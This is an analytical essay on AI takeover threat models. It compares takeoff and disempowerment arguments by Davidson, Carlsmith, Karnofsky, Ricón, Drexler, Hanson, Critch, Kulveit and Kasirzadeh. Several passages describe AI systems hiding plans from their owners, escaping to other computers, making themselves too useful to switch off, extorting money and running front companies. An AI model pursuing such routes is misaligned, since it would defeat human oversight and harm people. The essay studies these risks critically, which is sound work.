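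Slow-takeoff accounts also differ from the fast takeover scenario in how their premises combine. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that each factor he was about to list made the situation only a little worse, so removing almost all of them would still leave some risk. One factor is having many AI systems, which makes it harder for people to study each one closely. The fast takeover scenario, by contrast, requires all three of its premises.

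### One scale for all AI systems

Davidson asked how long AI would take to get from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. In 2023 he gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% that it would take less than three and 80% that it would take less than ten, but said these probabilities were not robust. He estimated that AI would be far better than human professionals at nearly everything a year or less after it could do all the tasks.

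The model measures every AI system by its effective compute, the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles. A set of slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describes a feedback loop. Better AI automates more tasks, which attracts more investment and speeds up work on chips and algorithms, and these produce better AI.

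Davidson then had to guess how much more effective compute AI would need for the last 80% of tasks, and Astral Codex Ten describes his reasoning. Training the leading systems of the time took about 10^24 calculations, and an earlier estimate for human-level AI was 10^35, so the gap had to be smaller than 12 factors of ten. Since AI still seemed far from doing 20% of the work, he reduced the maximum to nine. Human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggested a small gap, but GPT-4 was about two factors of ten beyond GPT-3, and going from 20% to 100% of jobs seemed like a larger step than that. He settled on a range from one to nine, with most of the probability around four.

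The size of this gap matters more than the feedback does. In the model, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year, mostly because companies pay for larger training runs. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years without help from AI and about three with the feedback. The comparison is rough, because growth wouldn't stay constant and some of the investment would be a response to better AI. But it suggests that a short takeoff needs only the weak version of reinvestment returns, as long as the gap is small.

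The estimate of the gap depends on a strong assumption about transfer. It assumes that more effective compute makes a system better at every kind of work, and that tasks become automatable in a fixed order. Davidson allowed that companies would have to adapt a system to each job and supply equipment, since even a very clever AI can't mend a pipe without a robot body. But he assumed that a single quantity determines whether a system is clever enough for a job.

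If 90% of tasks can be automated with up to 10,000 times more computation and the rest need a billion times more, then at tenfold growth a year full automation takes nine years instead of four, unless AI that does 90% of the work greatly speeds up the rest. The uneven abilities of current systems make a long tail like this plausible. If each field needed its own data and exercises, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, total computation would be a poor guide to when AI could do the last tasks. Yudkowsky's side rejects the computation scale for the opposite reason, that if someone invents a much better kind of AI than deep learning, systems could jump from far below human level to far above it with hardly any more computation.

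Davidson did not assume that clever AI could do without everything else. He used a standard economic formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other, and a simple form of it is:

output = (½ × H^ρ + ½ × M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- H is the input to tasks that AI cannot do, such as human work or machinery.
- M is the input to tasks that AI does.
- ρ (rho) is how easily one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes, and below 0 a shortage of either holds up the whole.

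According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson set ρ at −0.5, based on the most similar cases in economics. If H stays at 1 while M rises from 1 to 100, output rises only to about 3.3, and even an unlimited M would raise it only to 4. Hundreds of millions of AI workers would then spend most of their time waiting. The limit disappears only once AI can also do the tasks in H, which is why the model's growth becomes explosive close to full automation. Most changes to the model's other assumptions only moved the date of the explosion, but tight enough bottlenecks prevented it.

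Davidson's later papers, with Houlden and with Eth in 2025, start roughly where this model ends. They hold hardware fixed, so acceleration can continue only if the strong version of reinvestment returns is true. They still measure ability on a single scale. When Davidson and Houlden count more efficient training as extra ability, they treat the gain as helping with research in general.

### Carlsmith's six premises

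Carlsmith's report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as science, hacking, persuasion, and business or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of goals. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help them. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

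- By 2070, building such systems will be possible and affordable (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause a great deal of damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
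- Some of this power-seeking will grow until people have permanently lost nearly all their power (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the premises involves an intelligence explosion, a single system or a sudden strike. The fifth is about total power-seeking, so many systems could each contribute. The systems must be better than the best humans at some tasks, which is a stronger assumption than the weak version of task returns, but they don't have to be far better or good at everything.

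Carlsmith's fifth premise openly states the assumption that ability leads to power, and he treats it as doubtful, giving it 40%. At 10%, his total would be about 1.3%, and at 80% it would be about 10%. The assumption is harder to notice in his description of the systems, which refers to tasks that give significant power "in today's world". Today, someone who could hack better than anyone else would gain a great deal of power. If banks and armies used equally good AI for defence, the same skill would bring much less, so a system could fit the description and still have little chance of taking control.

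Which version of conversion the fifth premise needs depends on how much people rely on AI by then. Under the fourth premise, people are already using the systems and have suffered enormous damage. The weak version can be enough if AI is running supply chains, trading firms and military logistics, but the premise needs the strong version if people have kept AI in narrow roles and can still switch it off. The trillion dollars of damage could make either case more likely, because it might lead governments to act or might show that they can't.

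### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky replaced superior quality with quantity. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just finished training a human-level system owns enough computers to run an enormous number of copies. Nintil gives the figures he relied on. Training takes about 10^30 calculations, and one copy needs 10^14 a second to think at roughly human speed:

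10^30 calculations / 10^14 calculations per second = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 seconds / (3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 3 × 10^8 years

The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Copies don't sleep, so each could work about 8,760 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for a person working full-time. Together they would do the work of about 1.4 billion full-time workers, more than a third of the world's workforce. Karnofsky thought that an AI population of roughly human size, with human-like skills and the aim of taking power from people, would be a danger to civilisation even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

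Ricón objected that the calculation ignores memory. GPT-3 needed about 350 gigabytes, and he assumed it was trained on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes each. These chips have enough computing power to run about 85,000 copies at roughly a word per second (Ricón says 125,000, but his own figures give the lower number), but only enough memory for about 90. He allowed for a hundredfold increase from future efficiency gains, which would still leave the number of copies far short of hundreds of millions.

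The memory limit is less severe than this, because a loaded model can work on many tasks at once, with each task needing only some extra memory for its own text. So 90 loaded copies could run many more workers, though each worker would be slower than one with a whole copy to itself. The total is very uncertain, but training still takes far more computation than running. Davidson's model has a similar example, in which a tenth of the training hardware runs 100 million AI researchers. That isn't independent support, since both men worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and used its earlier estimates of the computation needed for human-level AI.

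Because Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of copies, it needs neither the strong version of task returns nor any reinvestment returns. It still needs a system with human-like skills in the fields that matter for a takeover, although developers could train it in each one. The argument now depends mostly on conversion. A third of the world's workforce would be a great power if it had land, weapons and money, but the copies would start with none of these and would run on computers that belong to someone else.

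Large groups have often lacked power. In 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants and some 70,000 British soldiers, with a larger Indian army under British officers, ruled nearly 300 million people in India, partly because those people could not easily organise against them. Copies of an AI might organise much more easily, because they could exchange messages instantly and, if they came from the same trained model, would probably have similar aims. However, the owners of the computers could read the messages and turn the machines off, so the copies would need to hide their plans, escape to other computers, or make themselves too useful to switch off. The last option would bring the argument close to Christiano's, in which the danger comes from work that people have already handed over to AI.

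### Leaving self-improvement out

Ricón thought that many people dismissed AI risk because the usual stories contained too much science fiction. He therefore excluded advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and the power to talk anyone into anything, which those stories rely on. His AI makes no radical scientific discoveries, persuades no better than the best human con artist, and starts out close to as good as it will ever be. It still has great speed, a vast memory and an advantage in planning. To isolate the question of who would win, he also assumed that the AI had a hostile goal and that efforts to make it safe had failed.

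To show how little this requires, Ricón imagined that everyone at Google could share thoughts, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times as fast. He concluded that such a company could threaten human survival, given enough time. Google had more than 100,000 employees, so together they would do about 10 million years of thinking each year. That is about a thirtieth of Karnofsky's total, but Ricón thought numbers were unimportant and that one fast, well-organised system was enough.

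The example needs only the weak version of task returns, because its members are ordinary skilled people who think faster. Ricón goes further and describes the AI as having a far more accurate picture of the world than any person has. He also doubted that greater intelligence gives much control over chaotic events. He mocked a story in which an AI sets off a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, and pointed out that even Hitler's rise could have failed at many points. His own scenarios mostly rely on speed and memory. In one, an AI goes through a department store's stolen records and recognises the name of an official in the American nuclear chain of command, which an ordinary thief would probably miss.

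Fast thinking helps less when work depends on slow physical processes. To someone who thinks 100 times as fast as other people, a two-week laboratory experiment would seem to last nearly four years. Ricón was unsure whether anyone could design good robots without trial and error and experts on site, and he thought that without nanotechnology an AI would need either robots or human helpers. The AI in his scenario therefore extorts money, as human hackers already do, founds a company under an invented name, hires people who never meet its supposed founder, and gradually builds factories. This would take years, during which employees, banks or the police could notice.

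Even without self-improvement, Ricón's scenario assumes a strong version of conversion, the idea that intelligence can be turned into power, because his AI starts with almost nothing. Ricón didn't think intelligence alone would be enough. He said that an AI in a data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London would also be severely limited. In his view, the danger comes from a world where strangers can rent computers, hire workers and open companies without meeting anyone. How easily intelligence becomes power would then depend partly on people's choices about identity checks, computer security and access to computing power.

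Ricón, for example, argued that a very large AI system couldn't hide on home computers, because they have too little memory and the connections between them are too slow. It could spread only to a few large data centres, and securing those would do much to contain it. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, thought such an AI could spread its work over distant computers with tolerable drawbacks, and might take over part of a data centre without the owners noticing. AI agents have already completed the first step in Ricón's scenario by breaking into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

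Ricón concluded that making society more resilient might be easier than making AI safe. Another reader, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to dealing with the risks of self-driving cars by building higher barriers along the motorway. Ricón accepted that making one system safe should take less work than adapting the whole world to unsafe ones. But he thought people would have to do some of both, because if a badly designed AI could easily take over the world, someone whose AI did exactly what it was told could do so just as easily.

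## What services-based and multipolar arguments assume

Ricón's scenario still has one AI system with a plan of its own, but other writers expect many systems, none of which has to plan a takeover. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an AI industry that improves rapidly without building a single superintelligent agent. Hanson argued in 2008 that no one team would get far ahead of the others in AI, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts from both sides.

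Three more accounts describe people losing control little by little. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch tells stories in which AI-run companies crowd people out. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms could add up to a collapse.

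The table gives the weakest version of each belief that would still support the argument. As with the slow-takeoff arguments, "none" means the argument works even if the belief is false.

| Argument | Reinvestment returns | Task returns | Transfer | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, dangers of AI services | Weak | Weak | Weak | None, unless one user gets far ahead |
| Hanson, fast growth without a single winner | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
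| Critch, slow story | None | Weak | Weak | Weak, but possibly strong at the end |
| Critch, fast story | Strong | Strong | Close to strong | Strong |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Weak | Weak, but across nearly all work | Weak, but possibly strong at the end |
| Kasirzadeh | None | Weak | None | None |

### A service that builds services

Drexler started from the way people already develop AI, which involves many separate tasks, such as writing training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these needs a system that can do everything. Developers can automate them one at a time, and each automated task makes the next easier to automate. Eventually the industry can offer a service that builds new AI services. If a customer asks for an AI to design bridges, other AI systems work out what the customer needs, then build, test and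 later upgrade the product. The industry as a whole can then learn to do any job, although no single system in it can.

The services-based account depends on separating the ability to learn from the competence that learning produces. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he already knows what to do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems in his field. People usually have both qualities, so one word covers them. AI developers routinely separate them by training a model and then releasing a fixed version that does its job but no longer learns. Drexler thinks Good and Bostrom blurred the distinction when they defined superhuman intelligence by what a system can do.

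The distinction matters most for transfer. A system with a very general ability to learn can acquire almost any skill, given enough time, data and computing power, but it still has to learn each one. In Drexler's picture, even a system that excelled at AI research would still need training in hacking and politics, and developers could just as well train separate products for those tasks. Copying spreads an existing skill quickly, as when every car in a fleet downloads what the manufacturer learned from all the others, but it doesn't add new skills.

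Drexler also gave an illustrative example of how developers could get a safe general learner from AI systems that nobody trusts. The systems would compete to write learning programs, and developers would keep the shortest ones that could still learn tasks such as translating, designing spacecraft and proving theorems. Facts about history, chemistry or people would make a program longer without helping it learn, so the competition would remove them. A program without knowledge of people would have no basis for plotting against them.

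Language models have made the separation of learning from competence harder to maintain. In 2019 Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training a single system on radically different tasks, but developers now train language models that way. He foresaw that a translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, and he answered that training would focus all of it on translating. That answer is less reassuring when the same model also works as an agent that browses the web and runs programs. But the separation doesn't depend on how many products a model serves, and developers can still release fixed versions with limited access to tools.

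### Fast improvement without an agent

Drexler found Good's intelligence explosion plausible but objected to the assumption that one system has to improve itself. In the fast takeover scenario, the system becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at seizing power, so its developers would have an excellent research tool before they had a dangerous agent. They could use that tool to speed up the research they were already doing. Combining every step of that research in one independent agent would make the engineering harder and add nothing a customer would pay for.

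He also thought that people could supervise such research without slowing it down. Basic research produces algorithms and tools, which don't act on the world until someone builds them into a product. People could set the goals and watch the results without taking part in each step. They would need to be more closely involved in applications such as medicine, but finding out what people want is part of the job there.

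His argument for a full range of services needs only the weak version of reinvestment returns. He wrote that automation could raise AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", which can happen even as progress slows. If automation cuts researchers' hours to a hundredth and halves the pace of progress, progress per hour is 50 times as high. His suggestion that the loop could also become explosively fast needs the strong version, unless hardware grows quickly too.

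The dangers that remain come mainly from what people do with the services. The services could help terrorists, speed up arms races, and build the kind of independent, self-modifying agent that Drexler considered unnecessary. He expected somebody to create one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. Companies could also sell products that harm the people who enjoy them, as addictive games already do. Connected services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone having designed one. Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and thought a system built to make as much money as possible would be especially hard to deal with.

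None of these dangers requires an AI to turn its own intelligence into power. Drexler pointed out that Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" are relative, since by definition only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. An AI that could break into any computer built in 2019 would have what Drexler calls a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if everyone else lacked AI of similar quality to defend their computers. He therefore proposed using AI services to prepare defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. AI attackers and defenders would compete in simulations, and people would then deploy the best defences with ample resources, along with surveillance of anyone who might be building a physical threat.

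### Thousands of small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. Its tool A helps engineers improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and repeats the loop until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that such loops contribute to growth, but he thought that they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

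The closest real example Hanson knew was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make a team better at improving its own tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century years before almost everyone else, and skilled people worked on his plan, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them.

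Competitors would tend to stay close together if progress depended on many small ideas. Suppose ten teams are making a product that benefits from 10,000 small ideas, and each team has an even chance of finding each idea. A typical team finds about 5,000, and the best of the ten is only about 1.5% ahead of the average. If the product depends on one big idea instead, the teams that find it are far ahead of those that don't. Hanson listed this "lumpy" kind of design among the conditions that let a winner pull far ahead. Other conditions keep competitors level, such as shared technical standards, trade between the firms and leaks of information. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than some earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

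Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He put most weight on how much past wins help a competitor win again, and on how quickly a competitor's output makes it better at the work. In the example, a team whose existing ideas made new ones easier to find could get far ahead of the others even though every idea was small. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson saw no reason to expect AIs to have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

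Engelbart is a single case, and his tools helped people write and communicate but didn't think for them. AI that does the research itself is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The steady improvement of computer-generated faces fits Hanson's view better, but people did that work, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI did the research.

Hanson expected a change as large as the earlier ones from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, after which the world economy might double in weeks or months. Growth could be this fast because factories can build machine workers much faster than parents can raise children. If it takes the economy a month to build as many machines and factories as it already has, output doubles about once a month. The growth rate is very high but constant, and every firm that buys the machines can share in the growth. Such growth needs only the weak version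 of reinvestment returns, because the economy keeps adding hardware. Hanson thus believes that machines can come to do most work and that tools improve one another, but he rejects the ideas that a few deep insights would make one system good at everything and that its builders would take over as a result.

### Companies that no longer need customers

Hanson's forecast is about growth and doesn't say that people would lose control. Critch's stories show how they might. In the slow one, competing firms sell software that analyses a company's finances, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Critch then follows the consequences:

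1. Managers discover that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with robot factories. Together they can soon operate without anything from outside the group, which Critch calls the production web.
3. One company adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous payoffs.
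4. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
5. People get cheap goods, and competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers are better off, so nobody can build a legal case against the web.
6. People finally agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs", and nobody can shut them down.

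Critch varied the details of his stories to show that the outcome doesn't depend on them. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the others must follow or lose importance. He compared the process with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the group still arrives even though different people lead at different times. In the stories, competition to produce more keeps the process going in the same way, so correcting or closing one AI company would leave a gap for another to fill.

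The slow story requires management software that outperforms managers (the weak version of task returns) and separate products for separate jobs (the weak version of transfer). It would work even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, because human programmers could write the software. The companies gain influence because customers buy from them and managers delegate to them, so that stage requires only the weak version of conversion. Critch also assumes robots that can build almost anything, which is a claim about machinery more than intelligence.

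Critch's story also assumes that not every company's AI does what its shareholders want. If all the AIs did, the shareholders would still own the profits, and they would presumably tell the AIs to stop using up the oxygen. Competition could still produce a great deal of pollution, as it does now, but the owners would have a reason to support limits on it and the means to enforce them. In the story, training for productivity has given the companies aims that nobody can work out, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.

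### The fast version

Critch's fast story ends in the same way, but much sooner. To promote its digital currency, a company releases free software that negotiates deals. Within 90 days, many programs that developers build with it can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Some publish anonymous news that makes companies more willing to deal with them. They give away houses, which makes people reluctant to oppose them, and they broker a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons after armed drones have visited some of the leaders. Finally, three of them start covering the Earth with factories, each of which takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. Even if each factory lasted only one day, one factory would have nearly ten million successors on the tenth day.

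This version needs something close to the strong form of every belief. Programs made for bargaining become experts in finance, news, engineering and diplomacy, partly through their own AI research. They understand markets and governments far better than people do. Companies can't build many chip factories in 90 days, so better software must supply most of the gains. The programs start with no army or public office, yet within about a year they can get the nuclear powers to disarm. Critch dropped the single winner but kept almost all the rest of the strong view of intelligence, so an objection to that view applies about equally to his fast story and to the fast takeover scenario. The three programs avoid a conflict by dividing the planet between them, but whether rival superintelligent systems would cooperate is an open question.

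Another of Critch's stories doesn't depend on any of the four beliefs. Two hostile countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each system will automatically launch everything if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Adding human operators doesn't help if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The danger comes from the policy of deterrence and the faulty detector, and a more intelligent system might reduce it.

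### Influence lost one role at a time

Critch's companies have aims that conflict with human survival. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems have also always needed people to function, which limits how much they can harm people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much this dependence matters because nobody has seen a society without it.

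The economy is their clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for work has made up around 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the buyers earn money too. If AI does most jobs better or more cheaply, wages stop being the main way people get a share of what the economy produces. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to use AI.

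People could still become richer for a while. If output grew tenfold while the share people controlled fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before but would no longer decide what most of the economy was for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities.

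The same process happens in culture and government. AI takes over much of the work of making art and even of keeping people company. As Jedlička (2026) summarizes the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the flood of AI-made content changes how culture evolves and may exploit human weaknesses. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say, and may end up with an effective AI-run bureaucracy that nobody can vote out. People might try to use one system to repair another, for instance by passing laws to protect jobs. But companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win policies that bring them more money.

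Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't need a leap in ability. AI has to be better value than people in nearly all roles, and developers could get there by training a different system for each role. This is the weak version of task returns and of transfer, but "nearly all" is a demanding condition. In the production formula that Davidson used, let H be the work that only people can do and M the work that AI does. In a competitive market, people's share of income would be:

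share = H^ρ / (H^ρ + M^ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, as Davidson assumed, people earn half of all income when H and M are equal. If the amount of AI work then grows a hundredfold, their share rises to about 91%, because human work becomes relatively scarce and its pay rises. The share falls only when AI can do the tasks in H as well, since no employer then has to pay a person more than the AI would cost. So if AI cannot do some essential tasks until late in the process, wages could hold up or even rise until then and drop quickly afterwards, even if AI improves steadily. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that companies will reorganise their work to avoid the tasks only people can do, which would raise ρ and make the decline more gradual.

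### Small harms that add up

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions keep running but serve people less and less, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account they break down. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes one overwhelming event, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually push society past a critical point. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, which excludes accumulative catastrophes.

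People usually discuss the smaller harms as ethical or social problems. According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital security and biosecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the next. For example, if hackers shut down a large bank, the central bank can persuade most people to wait by announcing that their savings are safe, as long as people trust the authorities. But if years of AI-made fakes have taught people to disbelieve every announcement, they may all try to withdraw their money at once, causing other banks to fail too.

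None of this requires an AI that is broadly competent or gains power of its own. AI only has to do a fraudster's or a propagandist's work more cheaply, and it may not have to do it well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional result of many systems whose competence can vary. The demanding assumption is that society would never recover from the collapse. Countries have recovered from world wars, epidemics and financial crises, so Kasirzadeh needs a reason why this collapse would be permanent, and beliefs about intelligence don't provide one.

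### Whether competition forces people to hand over decisions

Critch, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, expect competition to push people out of decision-making. Drexler thought this was true only of decisions that depend on speed, such as guiding a missile or trading shares in fractions of a second. Strategic decisions allow more time, and mistakes in them do more harm. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. American governments have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it includes plans for immediate retaliation, so slow human planning is compatible with a fast response. Drexler concluded that leaders would have little reason to give up strategic control.

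The person's choice means little if the adviser manipulates it, and Drexler explained how training could avoid this. Suppose plan A would gain a company 100, but its managers are only 50% likely to accept it. Plan B would gain 80, but it flatters the managers, so they are 90% likely to accept it. If developers train the adviser to get the best results, it proposes B, because the expected gain is 72 for B and 50 for A. If they train it on what each plan would gain once accepted, A scores 100 and B scores 80, so it proposes A, and flattery no longer helps its score. But Drexler admitted that companies sell advice in a market, where customers may prefer the adviser that flatters them.

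His argument is convincing as long as the people choosing can tell a good option from a bad one. It also depends on how much human approval slows growth. Suppose a company that keeps people in charge grows by 8% a year, and a fully automated rival that starts at the same size grows by 10%. After ten years the rival is only about 20% larger, which leaves plenty of time for new laws or a change of mind. If the two grow by 30% and 100% a year, the rival is about 74 times as large after ten years. The claim that competition leaves people no choice is much stronger if growth is very fast. Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues assume fast growth, but without it people have more time to respond.

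### Why people could not take control back

Jedlička objects that gradual accounts describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes things worse. He points out that people act on what they believe is coming. For example, a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank by leading customers to empty their accounts. People who expect AI to take their jobs or their influence may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička suggests that the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of advanced AI rather than from AI itself.

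Some resistance of this kind already exists, such as local opposition to American data centres. But the criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Similarly, Jedlička shows that conflict is likely, but not that the opponents of AI would win.

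Strong beliefs about intelligence can return here unstated. Critch says that people can't shut the production web down because its sites are "well-defended". Governments have overridden industries that they depended on. The United States took over its railways during the First World War and closed all its banks for several days in 1933. It could do so because it had the police and the army. Critch doesn't say how AI-run companies would withstand an army. Either people must have let them acquire weapons, which requires only the weak version of conversion, or the companies must be able to outwit and outfight the state without having been given weapons, which requires the strong version.

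One of his variants avoids the problem. In it, some people ask the government to close the companies, but it could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. The companies stay open because people are divided, so no AI has to be cleverer or stronger than a government. This explanation would also suit Kulveit and colleagues better than their suggestion that AI could give states enough influence over culture to keep citizens from organising. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a single conversation with AI changes opinions for a few months at most. To prevent opposition for decades, a state would need to expose citizens to AI persuasion constantly or persuade them much more effectively than anyone has yet measured.

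Drexler's hopes for security also rest on the strong assumption that defenders will get excellent AI services first and put them to use before anyone attacks. He accepted that automated AI research could put the leading project far ahead of the next one, and that the leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. That scenario would again involve rapid improvement, no comparable rival and the power to take control, although the leader might be a company or a government instead of an AI.

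## Whether one view of intelligence is the common cause

Critics of the fast takeover scenario multiply the chances of its three premises (rapid self-improvement, the lack of a comparable rival, and a decisive strike). Defenders reply that one view of intelligence, the strong view, supports all three. This can be a psychological claim that people who hold the strong view tend to accept all three premises, or a claim about the world that each premise is more likely to come true if the strong view is correct.

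Suppose three buses leave a village each morning. Some villagers think the bus company is unreliable and expect all three to be late, while others trust it and expect all three to be on time. A survey would find that villagers who expect one bus to be late also expect the others to be late, but it wouldn't show that the buses tend to be late on the same mornings. The buses would tend to be late together if they all crossed a bridge that the council sometimes closed, whatever the villagers thought of the company.

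Only the claim about the world affects how likely the whole scenario is. Even if everyone who believed one takeover premise also believed the other two, that alone would be no reason to think the three are more likely to be true together. If the psychological claim is true, though, evidence against the strong view should change people's minds about all three premises at once.

### Reichenbach's conditions

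The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out what a common cause is in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, three years after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains his idea. Suppose two events, A and B, happen together more often than they would by chance. Then either one of them causes the other, or an earlier event C causes both. If C is a common cause, four conditions hold (the upright line means "given"):

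- p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C). When C has happened, A and B are independent.
- p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) × p(B | not C). When C has not happened, they are also independent.
- p(A | C) > p(A | not C). C makes A more likely.
- p(B | C) > p(B | not C). C makes B more likely.

Reichenbach's term for the independence is screening off. Once you know whether C happened, learning that A happened tells you nothing more about B.

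His example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad 10% of the time, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). Instead, both are ill 7.3% of the time, made up of 6.4% when the food is bad (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.9% when it is not (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1).

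A theatre manager could check this by counting illnesses over many seasons. Takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can count how often the three premises come true together, and the probabilities can only express how confident somebody is. The reasoning still works, because a person who is unsure whether the strong view is true can ask how likely each premise would be if that view were true and if it were false.

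The three premises may also go together for reasons other than a common cause, such as overlap. A system that can take control against all opposition almost always has no rival of similar strength. If there is a 50% chance of a system without such a rival and a 30% chance of a successful decisive strike, the chance of both is close to 30%, not the 15% it would be if the two were independent.

Another reason is that one premise can help make the next true. Rapid self-improvement makes it harder for rivals to keep up, and the lack of rivals makes a decisive strike easier. These links would remain even if the strong view is true, so that view wouldn't fully explain why the premises are connected. Defenders can therefore be right that the premises are connected but wrong that a single view of intelligence connects them.

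### The effect on the joint probability

Suppose the strong view has a probability of 0.5, and each premise has a probability of 0.8 if the view is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose also that the premises are independent once we know whether the view is true, as Reichenbach's conditions require.

| | Strong view true | Strong view false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
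| Each premise comes true | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All three come true | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 |
| None comes true | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.26 |

A critic who multiplied the three premises' 50% chances would get a 0.125 chance that all three are true, but the correct figure is 0.26. The chance that none is true also rises from 0.125 to 0.26, so the chance that at least one is true falls from 0.875 to 0.74. A common cause therefore makes the complete scenario more likely, but it doesn't make an account that needs only one of the premises more likely.

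A common cause can also raise the joint chance only so far. In the critics' example, each premise has a 30% chance, and multiplying gives less than 3%. If we keep the values of 0.8 and 0.2, the strong view needs a probability of one in six to give each premise a 30% chance, and the joint chance is then about 9%. The joint chance could be at most 30%, if the premises always came true together or not at all, because the whole scenario can't be likelier than its least likely part.

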